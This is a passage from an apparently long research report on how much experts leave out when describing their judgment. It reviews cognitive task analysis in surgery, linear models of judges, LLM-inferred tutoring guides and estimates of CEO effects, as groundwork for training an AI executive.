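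Reports made during a task are far more reliable. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people stated their rule on each trial before placing the card, and they broke it on only 11 of 34,408 trials. Asking people to say what they are already thinking changes their thinking little, but asking them to justify each step can change it, because they must attend to things they would otherwise ignore.

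Thinking aloud still leaves gaps, and Ericsson and Simon expect them to grow with practice. Once a person has repeated a step often enough, it no longer passes through short-term memory, so the person can't report it. In one study, students who had used a remembered link to learn word pairs mentioned the link less often after ten extra rounds of practice. Chess grandmasters similarly tend not to mention what led them to recognize a good move. So what experts say while thinking aloud is fairly trustworthy, but they are likely to leave out the most where they are most skilled. A manager also can't think aloud in front of the project lead whose estimate she doubts.

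### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Software builders ran into these gaps in the 1970s and 1980s, when they tried to turn experts' explanations into programs. These programs, called *expert systems*, reasoned with if-then rules that builders obtained from specialists, largely through interviews. Obtaining the rules was so slow, and the results so incomplete, that the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and others called knowledge acquisition the field's bottleneck.

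In the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program to advise doctors on bacterial infections. Doctors and programmers went through cases together, wrote rules, ran the program and corrected the rules when the advice looked wrong. They ended up with several hundred rules, which worked well on a narrow task. In a 1979 test on ten cases of meningitis, outside specialists approved MYCIN's treatment in 65% of their ratings. The best-rated of five specialists on the Stanford faculty got 62.5%.

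William Clancey, also at Stanford, then tried to use the same rules to teach medical students. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983), he described how much of the doctors' knowledge was missing from the rules. One rule was to avoid giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, but didn't include the reason, which is that the drug discolors growing teeth. A doctor who knows the reason can break the rule when a child's life is at stake, but a program with only the rule can't tell when to do so. Another rule checked that the patient was an adult before asking about alcoholism. Its author chose that order because small children are not alcoholics, but left the reason out of the rule.

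Any doctor could have supplied these reasons, but nobody wrote them down because MYCIN gave good advice without them. The builders had more trouble with strategy, meaning how a doctor comes to suspect meningitis and chooses what to ask next. MYCIN avoided this problem by working backward through its rules, which is not how doctors reason, so Clancey had to study how doctors approach a diagnosis before he could build a version for teaching.

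### Cognitive task analysis step by step

*Cognitive task analysis* is a family of interview methods for uncovering the judgments behind skilled work. In *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, Militello (2026) describes a version that she and Robert Hutton published in 1998 for people with no training in psychology. The first three steps below come from that version. The last two follow the procedure that Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) used with six trauma surgeons in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*.

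1. The analyst asks the expert to break the task into three to six steps and to mark those that need the most judgment.
2. For the difficult steps, the analyst works through a set of prompts. They ask for real examples, the signs the expert noticed, and what a novice would find hard.
3. The expert works through an invented case and explains what they would notice and do at each point.
4. The analyst writes down every action and decision, with the conditions for choosing each alternative, and the expert corrects the draft.
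5. The analyst merges the drafts from several experts into one document and sends it back to all of them for review.

Suppose the head of operations says she checks whether a project plan is realistic. An analyst would ask about the last plan she thought was unrealistic, what made her doubt it, and what a new manager would have missed. She might then mention, perhaps for the first time, that the project's lead always promises unrealistically early dates.

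The method takes a lot of work. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, cite an estimate of 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of expertise. Analysts often cut the method short. Morozova, Martindale and Currie (2017), in *Identifying the Cognitive Demands on Experts' Decision Making in Liver Transplantation*, prepared an invented case for four transplant surgeons in Edinburgh but dropped that step because the surgeons had too little time.

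### How much surgeons leave out

Surgeons' omissions are easier to study because other surgeons can list the steps of an operation. Sullivan and colleagues told three colorectal surgeons to think aloud and describe every step and decision as thoroughly as possible, then filmed them teaching a colonoscopy to junior doctors. They later interviewed the same surgeons using cognitive task analysis, made a checklist from the interviews and compared it with the films.

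Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a shunt (a temporary tube) into a damaged leg artery. Four described the procedure from memory, five described it with instruments and visual aids, and one was interviewed using cognitive task analysis. An eleventh surgeon approved the final protocol produced from that interview.

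*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a third experiment, on the cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening of the airway through the front of the neck. Three surgeons taught the procedure on film, and interviews with three others helped produce a list of steps to compare with their teaching.

| Procedure | Who described it | Decision steps left out |
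|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy | 3 surgeons teaching | 57%, 62% and 75% |
| Artery shunt | 4 surgeons, from memory | nearly 70% |
| Cricothyrotomy | 3 surgeons teaching | 73% on average |

Writers on training often quote a figure of 70% from this research, but Clark and colleagues give two such figures in their abstract, for different things. They report that the task-analysis interview was about 70% more complete and accurate than unaided recall, and that surgeons working from memory omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. If surgeons recalled 30% of the steps and the interview captured all of them, the interview would have been more than three times as complete as recall. If a complete interview was 70% better than recall, surgeons omitted only about 41% of the steps from memory. Both figures could be right if the first also covers actions, which surgeons omit less often than decisions.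 In the cricothyrotomy experiment, they omitted 51% of the actions.

Later writers have stretched the second figure. Morozova and colleagues report that the surgeons omitted almost 70% of the *information* a novice needs. Yates, Feldon and Clark, in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, extend the claim to experts in general, who "omit about 70% of the decisions they make" when describing a complex task. The 2012 evidence for this claim comes from four surgeons describing one procedure. The other two experiments had results in the same direction, but they add only six surgeons, and the cricothyrotomy list contained five decisions.

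The percentages also depend on the list used for comparison. In the colonoscopy study, the list came from interviews with the same three surgeons, with a single analyst and no outside standard. In the cricothyrotomy experiment, surgeons described an average of 44% of the listed steps before prompting and 66% after it. The third they still left out, despite prompting designed to draw it out, may include steps that a competent surgeon does differently or considers unnecessary.

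Filling the gaps seems to help learners. Campbell and colleagues randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to learn the cricothyrotomy through either ordinary teaching or teaching based on their six interviews with surgeons. The second group scored 17.75 out of 19 when performing the procedure on a model, against 15.14 for the first. The two groups did not differ significantly on a written test of knowledge. But the scoring checklist came from the same interviews as the improved lessons, and one of the surgeons interviewed taught the second group. Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, make a related criticism of earlier studies, which changed both the content and the design of the lessons at once.

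### Why experts leave things out

Most of these researchers attribute the omissions to automatic skill. A surgeon who has done hundreds of colonoscopies no longer notices the separate decisions and so can't report them, much as Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts. But an omission doesn't prove this, because an expert may also forget what a beginner doesn't know. One of the colonoscopy teachers mentioned half of the essential steps but explained how to carry out only 26% of them. He may have been unable to explain the rest, or may not have realized that the trainee needed to hear it.

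Prompting helps distinguish steps that experts can't access from steps they can access but leave out. If a simple question brings out the missing step, the expert had access to it. The gain from 44% to 66% in the cricothyrotomy interviews suggests that surgeons have access to a good part of what they omit. A manager might likewise never mention that she talks to the engineers before believing a schedule, because she assumes that everyone does. When an expert writes a rubric for an AI developer without an interviewer, nobody asks such questions.

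The Edinburgh transplant surgeons sometimes struggled to recall examples for Morozova and colleagues, because cases in which their skill had prevented a complication were not memorable. Managers may also struggle to recall crises they prevented.

People also leave out reasons they would rather not state. The head of operations may not want the project lead to read that she distrusts his estimates, and she has to protect the engineer who told her in confidence that he is leaving. She may also be keeping the project alive partly because she proposed it. The surgical studies contain little about such motives, since explaining where to cut isn't embarrassing. The nearest hint comes from Edinburgh, where surgeons said novices find it hard to assemble a team partly because they fear getting a bad reputation for demanding more senior assistants. People can also hide an unwelcome motive from themselves.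 *Self-Knowledge*, a review of psychological research, treats this separately from mental processes that people can't observe at all.

The best way to recover what experts leave out depends on why they left it out. Better questions can bring out what an expert takes for granted, but they won't make it safe for a manager to name a colleague she distrusts. That requires confidentiality, which is hard to promise if her answers will train a system that her colleagues use. If a skill has become automatic, watching her use it may be more useful than asking her about it.

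### How far this applies to managers

None of these omission studies tested managers, so the closest evidence comes from jobs that share some features with management. Morozova and colleagues cite a 2013 study of financial traders in which the first two steps of the interview method were enough to identify the difficult judgments in their work. That is a more modest goal than measuring how much the traders left unsaid. In *Getting inside the expert's head*, four trauma team leaders, whose job is partly to direct other people, wore eye-tracking glasses during ten resuscitations and afterwards explained their thinking while watching the recordings.

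The surgical percentages should not carry over to managers, because calculating them requires an agreed list of correct steps. Surgeons can produce such a list for opening an airway, but two good managers might disagree about whether to cancel the billing project, each for sound reasons the other never considered.

The causes of omission probably carry over from surgeons to managers, though in different proportions. Managers argue over large decisions for weeks, so they should be more conscious of their reasoning than a surgeon is of hand movements. Few managers cancel enough projects for the decision to become automatic, though they may well read people in meetings automatically. But managers also have far more to hide than a surgeon teaching a standard procedure, and more time to settle on a respectable explanation.

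The timing of the question therefore matters. A company could use the trauma researchers' method by replaying a recorded meeting to the manager the same afternoon and asking what she was thinking when the lead gave his estimate. She might then mention the strain in his voice, but whether she mentions the engineer will depend on who else can read the transcript.

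## What can be inferred from experts' decisions without asking them

A company can study the decisions its head of operations has made instead of questioning her. If they follow a pattern, an analyst may be able to recover it, including parts she could not have described, by comparing the decisions with the facts she had at the time. Researchers have tried this since the early 1960s, first with simple equations and recently with language models. In several of their studies, a model built from an expert's decisions did better than the expert. The theorems on imitation do not guarantee this, since they only limit how much worse than the expert such a model can do.

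### Managers and their own average

Bowman (1963), in *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making*, studied a routine problem: how much a factory should produce, and how many people it should employ, in the coming period. The usual approach was to build a model of the factory's costs and calculate the cheapest plan. Bowman fitted a rule to what the managers had already decided. A simple rule of this kind might be

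production = a + b × (expected sales) − c × (stock on hand)

where a, b and c are the numbers that best reproduce the past decisions. This is behavior cloning with three adjustable numbers in place of billions.

Bowman tried the idea on half a dozen cases, including ice cream, chocolate, candy and paint plants around Boston (Remus, 1974, *Utilization of an Executive Decision Game to Test Bowman's Managerial Coefficient Theory*). The cases supported his claim that managers would do better to follow their own average rule than to decide afresh each time. He also thought this rule might outperform one calculated from a cost model, because such a model simplifies the factory, while experienced managers have dealt with the real one.

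His explanation was that managers are about right on average but too erratic. Moods and irrelevant events push single decisions up or down, and the fitted rule leaves these out. How much this helps depends on the shape of the costs. Suppose the extra cost of a decision grows with the square of its distance from the best one. Then, for some constant k,

average extra cost = k × (bias² + variance)

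Here bias is the distance between the manager's average decision and the best decision, and variance measures how widely her decisions scatter around that average. If the best output in a certain kind of week is 100 units, and her decisions average 102 with a standard deviation of 10, her extra cost is proportional to 2² + 10² = 104. A rule that always gives 102 would cut that to 4. For a manager who averages 110 with a standard deviation of 5, the figure is 10² + 5² = 125, and a rule that always gives 110 would cut it only to 100. Such a rule removes most of the extra cost only when the bias is smaller than the standard deviation.

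Bowman expected experienced managers to have little bias. Remus tested this with 107 students who each ran a firm for eight rounds of a competitive business game. Simple rules predicted their decisions well, but the players who finished lower were more erratic and more biased, a result he repeated in *Testing Bowman's Managerial Coefficient Theory Using a Competitive Gaming Environment* (1978). The players were beginners, so the results are weak evidence about experienced managers, but they do show the risk of copying someone's decisions without checking how well they turned out, because the copy will keep that person's biases.

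Kunreuther (1969), in *Extensions of Bowman's Theory on Managerial Decision-Making*, compared managers' production decisions at an electronics firm with a rule based on their average past decisions. When the managers drew up their first plans, they knew little about future sales, and the rule did considerably better than they did. When they later revised the plans using reliable information about sales of particular items, their decisions were clearly better than the rule's. Some of a manager's departures from her usual pattern are therefore noise, and others are responses to information that the rule doesn't include.

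### When a model of the judge is more accurate than the judge

Psychologists who fitted similar equations to the judgments of clinicians worked out exactly how these two effects balance. They used the *lens model*, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik and treats both the judgment and the real outcome as depending on the same set of recorded facts, called cues. Suppose the head of operations predicts how late each project will finish, using a file that lists its spending, missed milestones and staff changes. One equation predicts the real delay from these cues, and another predicts her forecast from them. Each is a weighted sum. Her accuracy, meaning the correlation between her forecasts and the real delays, is then

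accuracy = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

- Re is the correlation between the real delays and the best weighted sum of the cues. It measures how predictable delays are from the file.
- Rs is the correlation between her forecasts and the weighted sum that best reproduces them. It measures how consistently she applies her own weights.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two equations. It is high if she weights the cues roughly as she should.
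- C is the correlation between what the two equations leave unexplained. It is positive if she knows something useful that her equation misses, either because it is absent from the file or because she combines the cues in a way that a weighted sum can't express.
- The two square roots measure how much each equation leaves unexplained, and so how much room C has to matter.

If the company replaces her with the equation fitted to her forecasts, the accuracy is G·Re. Rs drops out because the equation is perfectly consistent, but any accuracy that came from C is also lost.

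If G = 1 and Re = Rs = 0.7, she weights the cues perfectly, but the file predicts delays only moderately well and she is only moderately consistent. With C = 0, her accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, while her model's is 0.70. Each square root is √0.51, so her unmodeled insight adds 0.51 × C. She is more accurate than her model only if 0.49 + 0.51C > 0.70, which means C must exceed about 0.41.

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) compared 29 clinical psychologists with equations that predicted their judgments. Each psychologist had judged whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic from eleven scores on a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted an equation to each psychologist's judgments without using the patients' diagnoses. For 25 of the 29, the equation matched the diagnoses more accurately than the psychologist did. When he fitted the equations to a tenth of the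 patients and tested them on the rest, the equations were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

| | Typical psychologist | Average of all 29 judgments |
|---|---|---|
| G (right weights) | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Re (predictability) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Rs (consistency) | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| C (unmodeled insight) | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| C needed to match the model | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Accuracy of the judgment | 0.28 | 0.35 |
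| Accuracy of its model | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The psychologists had some insight that the equations missed, but too little to make up for their inconsistency. Averaging the 29 psychologists' judgments removed most of the inconsistency, and a model of the average was slightly less accurate than the average itself. A company with several good managers might therefore gain more by pooling their opinions than by modeling one of them, though each manager would have to judge every case.

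The improvement from 0.28 to 0.31 is also small. An equation fitted directly to the diagnoses reached 0.46, so a company that knows how its past decisions turned out may do better by fitting a model to those outcomes than by copying the decision-maker.

### How much of the expertise is in the model

The equations' accuracy does not show that they had captured the psychologists' expertise and removed its errors, because equations without any expert's weights can predict just as well. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes equations that Dawes and Bernard Corrigan built by putting the cues on a common scale, choosing only whether each should count for or against, and drawing the weights at random. In a study of first-year grades at the University of Illinois, graduate students' predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades,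 and models of the students averaged 0.50. Random weights averaged 0.51, and equal weights reached 0.60. Equal weights did better than the models of the judges in all five studies that Dawes compared.

Weighted sums of the same cues tend to agree. If two cues are unrelated, a manager who counts the first twice as much as the second and a colleague who does the reverse will still produce scores that correlate at 0.80. Once the right cues are included with the right signs, the exact weights matter little. So a model's success in replacing a manager is weak evidence that it has learned her judgment. To show that it has, the model should also do better than a crude rule applied to the same facts.

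Dawes thought experts are most useful earlier, in knowing what to look for. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded a set of features, and rated the overall severity of each case. The ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients survived, but an equation using the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival. The doctors knew which features mattered but combined them poorly. The corresponding skill for the head of operations is noticing the strain in the project lead's voice, but an equation can use that observation only if she writes it down.

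Later reviews confirm the general result. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 259 judgment tasks (the version published in 2008 covers 249). Judges' accuracy averaged 0.55, and their models' accuracy averaged 0.64. C averaged only 0.05. It was 0.03 when the experimenter gave the judges the cues, but 0.13 when they had to find or assess the cues themselves, probably because they then used information the researchers had not recorded. Managers nearly always find their own cues, so their C may be higher than these studies suggest.

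Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, restricted their review to realistic tasks in which the judges got no feedback. Models again did better overall, with no clear sign that it mattered whether the judges were experts or which field they worked in. An earlier review, *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, concluded that such comparisons understate the models' advantage unless they correct for measurement error. The business experts in Kaufmann and Wittmann's collection performed as follows:

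| Judges and task | Model's accuracy minus the judges' |
|---|---|
| 3 loan officers, whether large firms could repay | +0.09 |
| The same officers, small firms | +0.02 |
| 13 executives, managers and sales staff, advertising sales of *Time* magazine | +0.07 |
| 5 securities analysts, returns on common stocks | +0.06 |
| 38 securities analysts, returns on securities | +0.03 |
| 43 loan officers, which firms would go bankrupt | +0.03 |
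| 16 agency managers, which life insurance salesmen would succeed | −0.08 |

The bankruptcy result depends on how the analyst handles the data. According to Dawes, the original study found that 77% of the officers outperformed their models. After Goldberg rescaled some skewed financial ratios, 72% of the models outperformed the officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly, compared with 74% for the average officer.

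The models clearly lost only once, when managers judged people. The agency managers had profiles with up to 64 facts about each salesman, and they may have combined these in ways that a weighted sum misses. A neural network could learn such combinations, so modern systems could capture part of C, but they could not learn from facts outside the profile.

### An assistant trained on the best agents' conversations

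Language models can apply the same approach to behavior that nobody has reduced to a list of numbers. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company that gradually introduced an AI assistant. The assistant monitored each customer chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Its developer had trained it on many of the company's past chats, labeled by outcome and by whether the agent was a top performer. The system could therefore learn what the best agents did differently without anyone asking them.

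Agents with access to the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents gained most, improving in both speed and quality. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant performed about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The weaker agents also began to write more like the stronger ones. Agents who had used the assistant kept some of their gains during outages.

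This pattern would be expected if the assistant had picked up the best agents' habits and passed them on. Part of it probably has other causes, since the assistant also pointed agents to technical documents and saved them typing. The outcome labels were also essential, because agents would have learned less from a system trained to copy the average agent. Support chats are unusual in that it is clear within the hour whether they worked.

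### Guidance inferred from tutors

The support assistant's suggestions don't reveal what it learned. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) had a language model put the experts' knowledge into words, then compared the result with what experts had said themselves.

The data came from recorded online math lessons with children in first to fifth grade. Each record contains the last four messages before the tutor's reply, ending with a pupil's mistake. It also contains the reply of the original tutor, who was a novice, and the reply that an expert teacher would have given. Other researchers had interviewed four expert tutors, using cognitive task analysis, and turned their answers into a three-step guide. The tutor infers the type of error, chooses a strategy and identifies its purpose, with a list of options for each step.

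Cho and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 320 of the records and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. It wrote an eight-step guide that included acknowledging the student's effort, asking questions that help the student find the mistake, and ending with encouragement. The team also had GPT-4o write one guide without the records and another from the records but limited to three steps.

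In the first experiment, GPT-4o used each guide to reply to mistakes in 122 conversations that had not been used to write the guides. It then scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. Replies based on the eight-step guide scored 0.246 points higher on average than replies based on the experts' stated guide. They scored 0.284 points higher than replies based on the guide written without records, so including the experts' behavior improved the scores. Limiting the guide to three steps lowered the score by 0.093 points.

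The second experiment tested whether the guides could teach people. Cho and colleagues recruited 500 adults with no experience of tutoring math, assigned each to one of the guides or to none, and analyzed 456 after excluding those who had ignored instructions or failed an attention check. Each person replied to five mistakes. Without a guide, they scored 0.843 points below the experts on the average of usefulness and caring. With the experts' stated guide the gap was 0.429, and with the inferred eight-step guide it disappeared (−0.088), a further improvement of 0.517 points. Most of those excluded had a guide, which may make guides in general look more effective than they are, but the two groups compared here were almost the same size after exclusions, with 91 and 87 people.

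The inferred guide's advantage was mostly in tone. Novices using it scored 0.818 points higher for caring than those using the stated guide, but not significantly higher for usefulness. In the first experiment, too, caring improved clearly, but the gain in usefulness could have been chance. Encouragement is the first step in the inferred guide, whereas the stated guide includes it as two of many options. About 60% of novices' replies with the inferred guide opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". The experts interviewed earlier may have thought kindness too obvious to stress. If so, the model recovered something they could have put into words but hadn't.

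A language model judging replies for caring may also simply score praise highly. To check the scoring, Cho and colleagues had eight people with tutoring experience, four undergraduates and four doctoral students, rate 40 replies without knowing where each came from, with six people rating each reply. Their average rankings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.707 overall, 0.787 for caring and 0.541 for usefulness. Scoring by another company's model, xAI's Grok 4 Fast, gave a similar pattern. The tutors' ratings make it unlikely that the gain in caring is just an artifact of GPT-4o's scoring. The weaker agreement on usefulness is more worrying, because that score comes closest to whether a pupil would learn, which the study did not measure.

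Two other comparisons make it doubtful that the overall score measures expertise. GPT-4o scored only about 0.04 points below the expert teachers with no guide, and 0.675 above them with the inferred guide. The team also tried general advice from two universities on correcting students, a baseline much like Dawes's equal weights. Replies based on this advice did about as well overall as replies based on the inferred guide, but the latter scored 0.40 and 0.60 points higher on usefulness. That lead is the best sign in the study that GPT-4o had learned something specific to teaching math.

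The result held when Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did all the steps. It failed with Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, whose inferred guide did worse than the experts' stated one. Scores also depended on the number of conversations used. With one to three, they were unstable and no better than those of the experts' stated guide. With more conversations, they eventually leveled off.

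### Which management decisions are similar

Support chats and tutoring replies are short, frequent and almost completely recorded. The expert tutors had never met the pupil and wrote their replies later from the recorded exchange, so they could hardly have used hidden context, which is the main obstacle to copying according to the formal results. Even so, Cho and colleagues left 158 of the 280 test conversations out of the scoring because the four messages did not make clear what the math problem was. A company that excluded every decision with an incomplete file would lose most of its important decisions.

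Some management work has these features. Production planning, reordering stock, approving credit and setting routine discounts all recur often, and the main facts are usually on file. The decisions made in Bowman's plants and by the loan officers are of this kind. An AI executive could probably learn such decisions from records if the managers it copied were good at them. Their skill depends partly on whether they had the regular conditions and prompt feedback that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein consider necessary for reliable intuition.

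Cancelling a late project is different in nearly every respect. Dawes notes that fitted weights do better than equal ones only with about 15 to 20 cases per cue. A manager's decisions on forty late projects are therefore enough to fit weights for two cues. A language model needs fewer examples because it has already learned a great deal about projects in general, but its advice may then mostly reflect that general knowledge, like the universities' advice on correcting students. To check, a company could compare a system trained on the manager's decisions with the same system given only a good textbook on project management.

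Even for decisions a fitted rule should not make, the company could run it alongside the head of operations and look at the cases where she departs from her own pattern. Kunreuther's managers had good reason to depart from their patterns once they had sales information, but their earlier departures had poor results. If the company asks her about those few cases soon afterwards, she may be able to say what she had heard, and the company would learn which facts to add to its files.

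### Scenario tests of managers

Psychologists have also tried to measure managers' tacit knowledge directly from their choices. In *Practical Intelligence in Real-World Pursuits*, Wagner and Sternberg (1985) gave people written work situations and asked them to rate possible responses, without having to justify their ratings. In one situation, a manager in the second year of the job wants rapid promotion, and the responses include getting rid of weak staff and appearing on local television. Later versions score people by how far their ratings are from the average ratings of a group of successful managers, so the answer key is itself inferred from experts' choices.

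Experienced managers scored higher on the test than students. Among managers, higher scores went with higher salaries and jobs at leading companies, though these correlations were mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. In a later study, 45 managers on a leadership course took the test and then worked through group business simulations. Their test scores correlated 0.61 with their rated performance, compared with 0.38 for an IQ test.

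Schmidt and Hunter (1993), in *Tacit Knowledge, Practical Intelligence, General Mental Ability, and Job Knowledge*, replied that the test measures ordinary job knowledge under a new name. They also argued that managers are a selected group who vary less in intelligence than people in general, which makes IQ look less important than it is. Gottfredson (2003), in *Dissecting Practical Intelligence Theory*, objected that the evidence came from a few small studies and that the theory's proponents had reported it selectively. The sample of 45 is too small to settle how much the test adds to IQ.

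For training an AI executive, the choice of answer key matters more than the dispute over IQ. Managers who rate responses by how well they serve a career may agree closely with one another and still not choose well for the organization. Salary does not distinguish choices that serve the career from choices that serve the organization, because both raise it. Whoever wrote the scenario has also already decided which facts are worth mentioning, so the test can show whether a manager weighs those facts as successful managers do, but not whether she would have noticed them in a meeting.

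## What company performance data reveal about good decisions

Outcome labels helped the customer-support assistant learn from the best agents, but they are harder to get for a decision like cancelling the billing project. The label would have to come from the company's results, which also depend on its other staff, its industry and luck. Economists and management scholars have spent decades trying to separate these influences, mostly for chief executives, whose names and company accounts are public.

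### Executives who change companies

An executive who spends a whole career at one company can't be told apart from the company in the data. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, therefore followed about 500 top executives who had each spent at least three years at two or more large US companies between 1969 and 1999. For each kind of decision, and for performance, they fitted an equation of the form

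result = year effect + company effect + company's measured traits + executive effect + error

The year effect accounts for booms and recessions, and the company effect accounts for lasting differences between companies. The executive effect is the remaining variation associated with the same person at both employers.

Accounting for individual executives raised the share of variation the equation explained from 25% to 36% for the number of acquisitions, and from 72% to 77% for return on assets (profit relative to what the company owns). An executive at the 75th percentile was associated with a return on assets about 3 percentage points above the typical executive's, and one at the 25th percentile with a return about 3 points below. The average return in the sample was 16%.

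Bertrand and Schoar also checked whether an executive's record at the first company predicted what happened at the second. They then repeated the check using the three years before the executive arrived there:

| Measure | After arrival | Before arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Dividends as a share of earnings | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Cash holdings | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Number of acquisitions | 0.49 | −0.02 |
| Debt | 0.40 | 0.02 |
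| Return on assets | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Investment | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The 0.40 for debt means that if an executive's first company had 10 points more debt than expected, the second tended to have 4 points more than expected. The second company usually changed only after the executive arrived. Most financial habits carried over more strongly than profitability did, so these data show more clearly that executives differ than which of them decide well.

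Bertrand and Schoar do not claim to have measured executives' causal effect on companies, because boards choose executives for a purpose. A board that has already decided to expand the company may hire someone known for acquisitions, and the company might have expanded under anyone.

Fee, Hadlock and Pierce avoided this problem in *Managers with and without Style* (2013) by studying chief executives' departures that were unrelated to the board's plans. An earlier version, *Managers Who Lack Style* (2011), covers 8,615 companies from 1990 to 2007. The researchers found no significant unusual change in growth, investment, debt or profitability after chief executives died, fell ill or, in some tests, retired in the normal way. Policies did change unusually after other departures, especially when the company probably had many possible successors to choose from. This suggests that boards pick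 a new chief executive to carry out a change they already want. *Managers with and without Style* concludes that managers' styles do not carry over between employers, and that the standard statistical test for them is unsuitable.

### When a chief executive dies suddenly

An average change near zero can hide large changes in both directions. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2023, revised 2026) covers 449 deaths of chief executives at listed US companies between 1980 and 2012. Of these, 152 were sudden, for example in car accidents. Sudden deaths are about as close as company data come to an experiment that assigns leaders at random.

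Over the four days around the news of an executive's sudden death, share prices fell by an average of only 1%, which could have been chance. But in a tenth of cases they fell by at least 13%, and in another tenth they rose by at least 11%. Prices fell by 3.4% on average when the executive was under 59 and rose by 4.4% when the executive was over 65. Shareholders apparently thought many companies would be better off under someone else.

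Investors were often right. Average profitability hardly changed after sudden deaths, as Fee and colleagues had found, but individual companies' profitability rose or fell more than usual. Companies whose share price had reacted worst were 8.5 percentage points more likely than similar companies to fail within three years, while those whose share price had reacted best were 5.7 points less likely. After deaths that followed an illness, Jenter and colleagues found no unusual movement in profitability. Fee and colleagues had combined the two kinds of death, which may be why they found so little.

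The evidence from sudden deaths is the best reason to think that company results contain information about individual executives. However, it reflects only an executive's overall effect relative to their successor, so it does not identify which of the executive's decisions were good.

### How much of the chief executive effect is chance

Management scholars have estimated how much of the variation in companies' results is associated with who the chief executive is. They first remove the variation explained by the year, the industry and the company, then measure how much more they can explain by giving each chief executive a separate average. They call this extra share the *CEO effect*, and most estimates have been near 15%.

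*The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects* (Fitza, 2014) argued that most of the CEO effect, the share of variation in company performance attributed to the chief executive, was chance. In Fitza's data the effect was 17.7%. When he replaced every company's return on assets with a random number, so that no executive could have any influence, the effect was still 13.3%. He estimated that between 3.9% and 5.0% of the variation could be attributed to CEOs and clearly distinguished from chance.

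Random numbers produce an effect because executives serve for only a few years. Over so short a time, an executive's average will differ from the company's by luck alone, and the method credits the difference to the executive. With N yearly results, each extra average absorbs about 1/N of the variation. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated Fitza's test with 20,348 yearly results from 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 companies. Luck alone should therefore give an effect of about

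(3,627 − 1,399)/20,348 = 10.9%

They got 11.0%. Quigley and Graffin pointed out that statisticians routinely correct for this with adjusted R-squared, which removes what extra terms would explain by luck. They also used a multilevel model, which estimates how widely executives differ instead of fitting a separate average to each.

| Method | CEO effect, real results | CEO effect, random numbers |
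|---|---|---|
| Fitza, uncorrected | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Quigley and Graffin, uncorrected | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, corrected | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, multilevel | 21.8% | 0.1% |

That answers the objection about random numbers, but real luck can last for years. Fitza (2017) replied in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from chance whichever method one uses. Quigley and Graffin had conceded that they could not rule out luck that coincides with an executive's tenure. A new chief executive may launch a product developed under the last one, or may inherit a scandal, as Mary Barra did with General Motors' faulty ignition switches. Quigley and Graffin expected such luck to make executives look less skilled than they are about as often as it makes them look more skilled, and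 so to cancel out.

The CEO effect measures spread, so luck that lasts a CEO's whole tenure adds to it instead of cancelling out as it would in an average. If skill and lasting luck are unrelated, their variances add. Suppose differences in skill move companies' returns with a standard deviation of 3 points, and lasting luck does the same. The measured variance is then 3² + 3² = 18, and half of the apparent effect of executives is luck. The 21.8% figure is therefore best read as a combination of skill and lasting luck in unknown proportions.

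Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle (2019), in *The relative importance of CEOs and non-CEOs over firm performance*, analyzed 2,687 chief executives and 11,501 other top managers and found that the other managers had smaller but still important effects on performance. A label such as "decided by the head of a profitable company" would therefore reflect much besides good judgment, including other managers' work.

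### What 1,114 chief executives did with their week

Researchers can get closer to decisions by recording what executives do. *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* (Bandiera, Prat and colleagues, 2020) extended Mintzberg's method from five executives to 1,114, all heads of manufacturing companies in Brazil, France, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. About 17% of those eligible took part. For one week, a researcher phoned each executive or their assistant every morning to ask about the day's plans, and again in the evening to ask what had happened. For every activity longer than 15 minutes, the researcher noted features such as its type, whether it was planned, how many people took part, and whether those people came from finance, production, a supplier or elsewhere.

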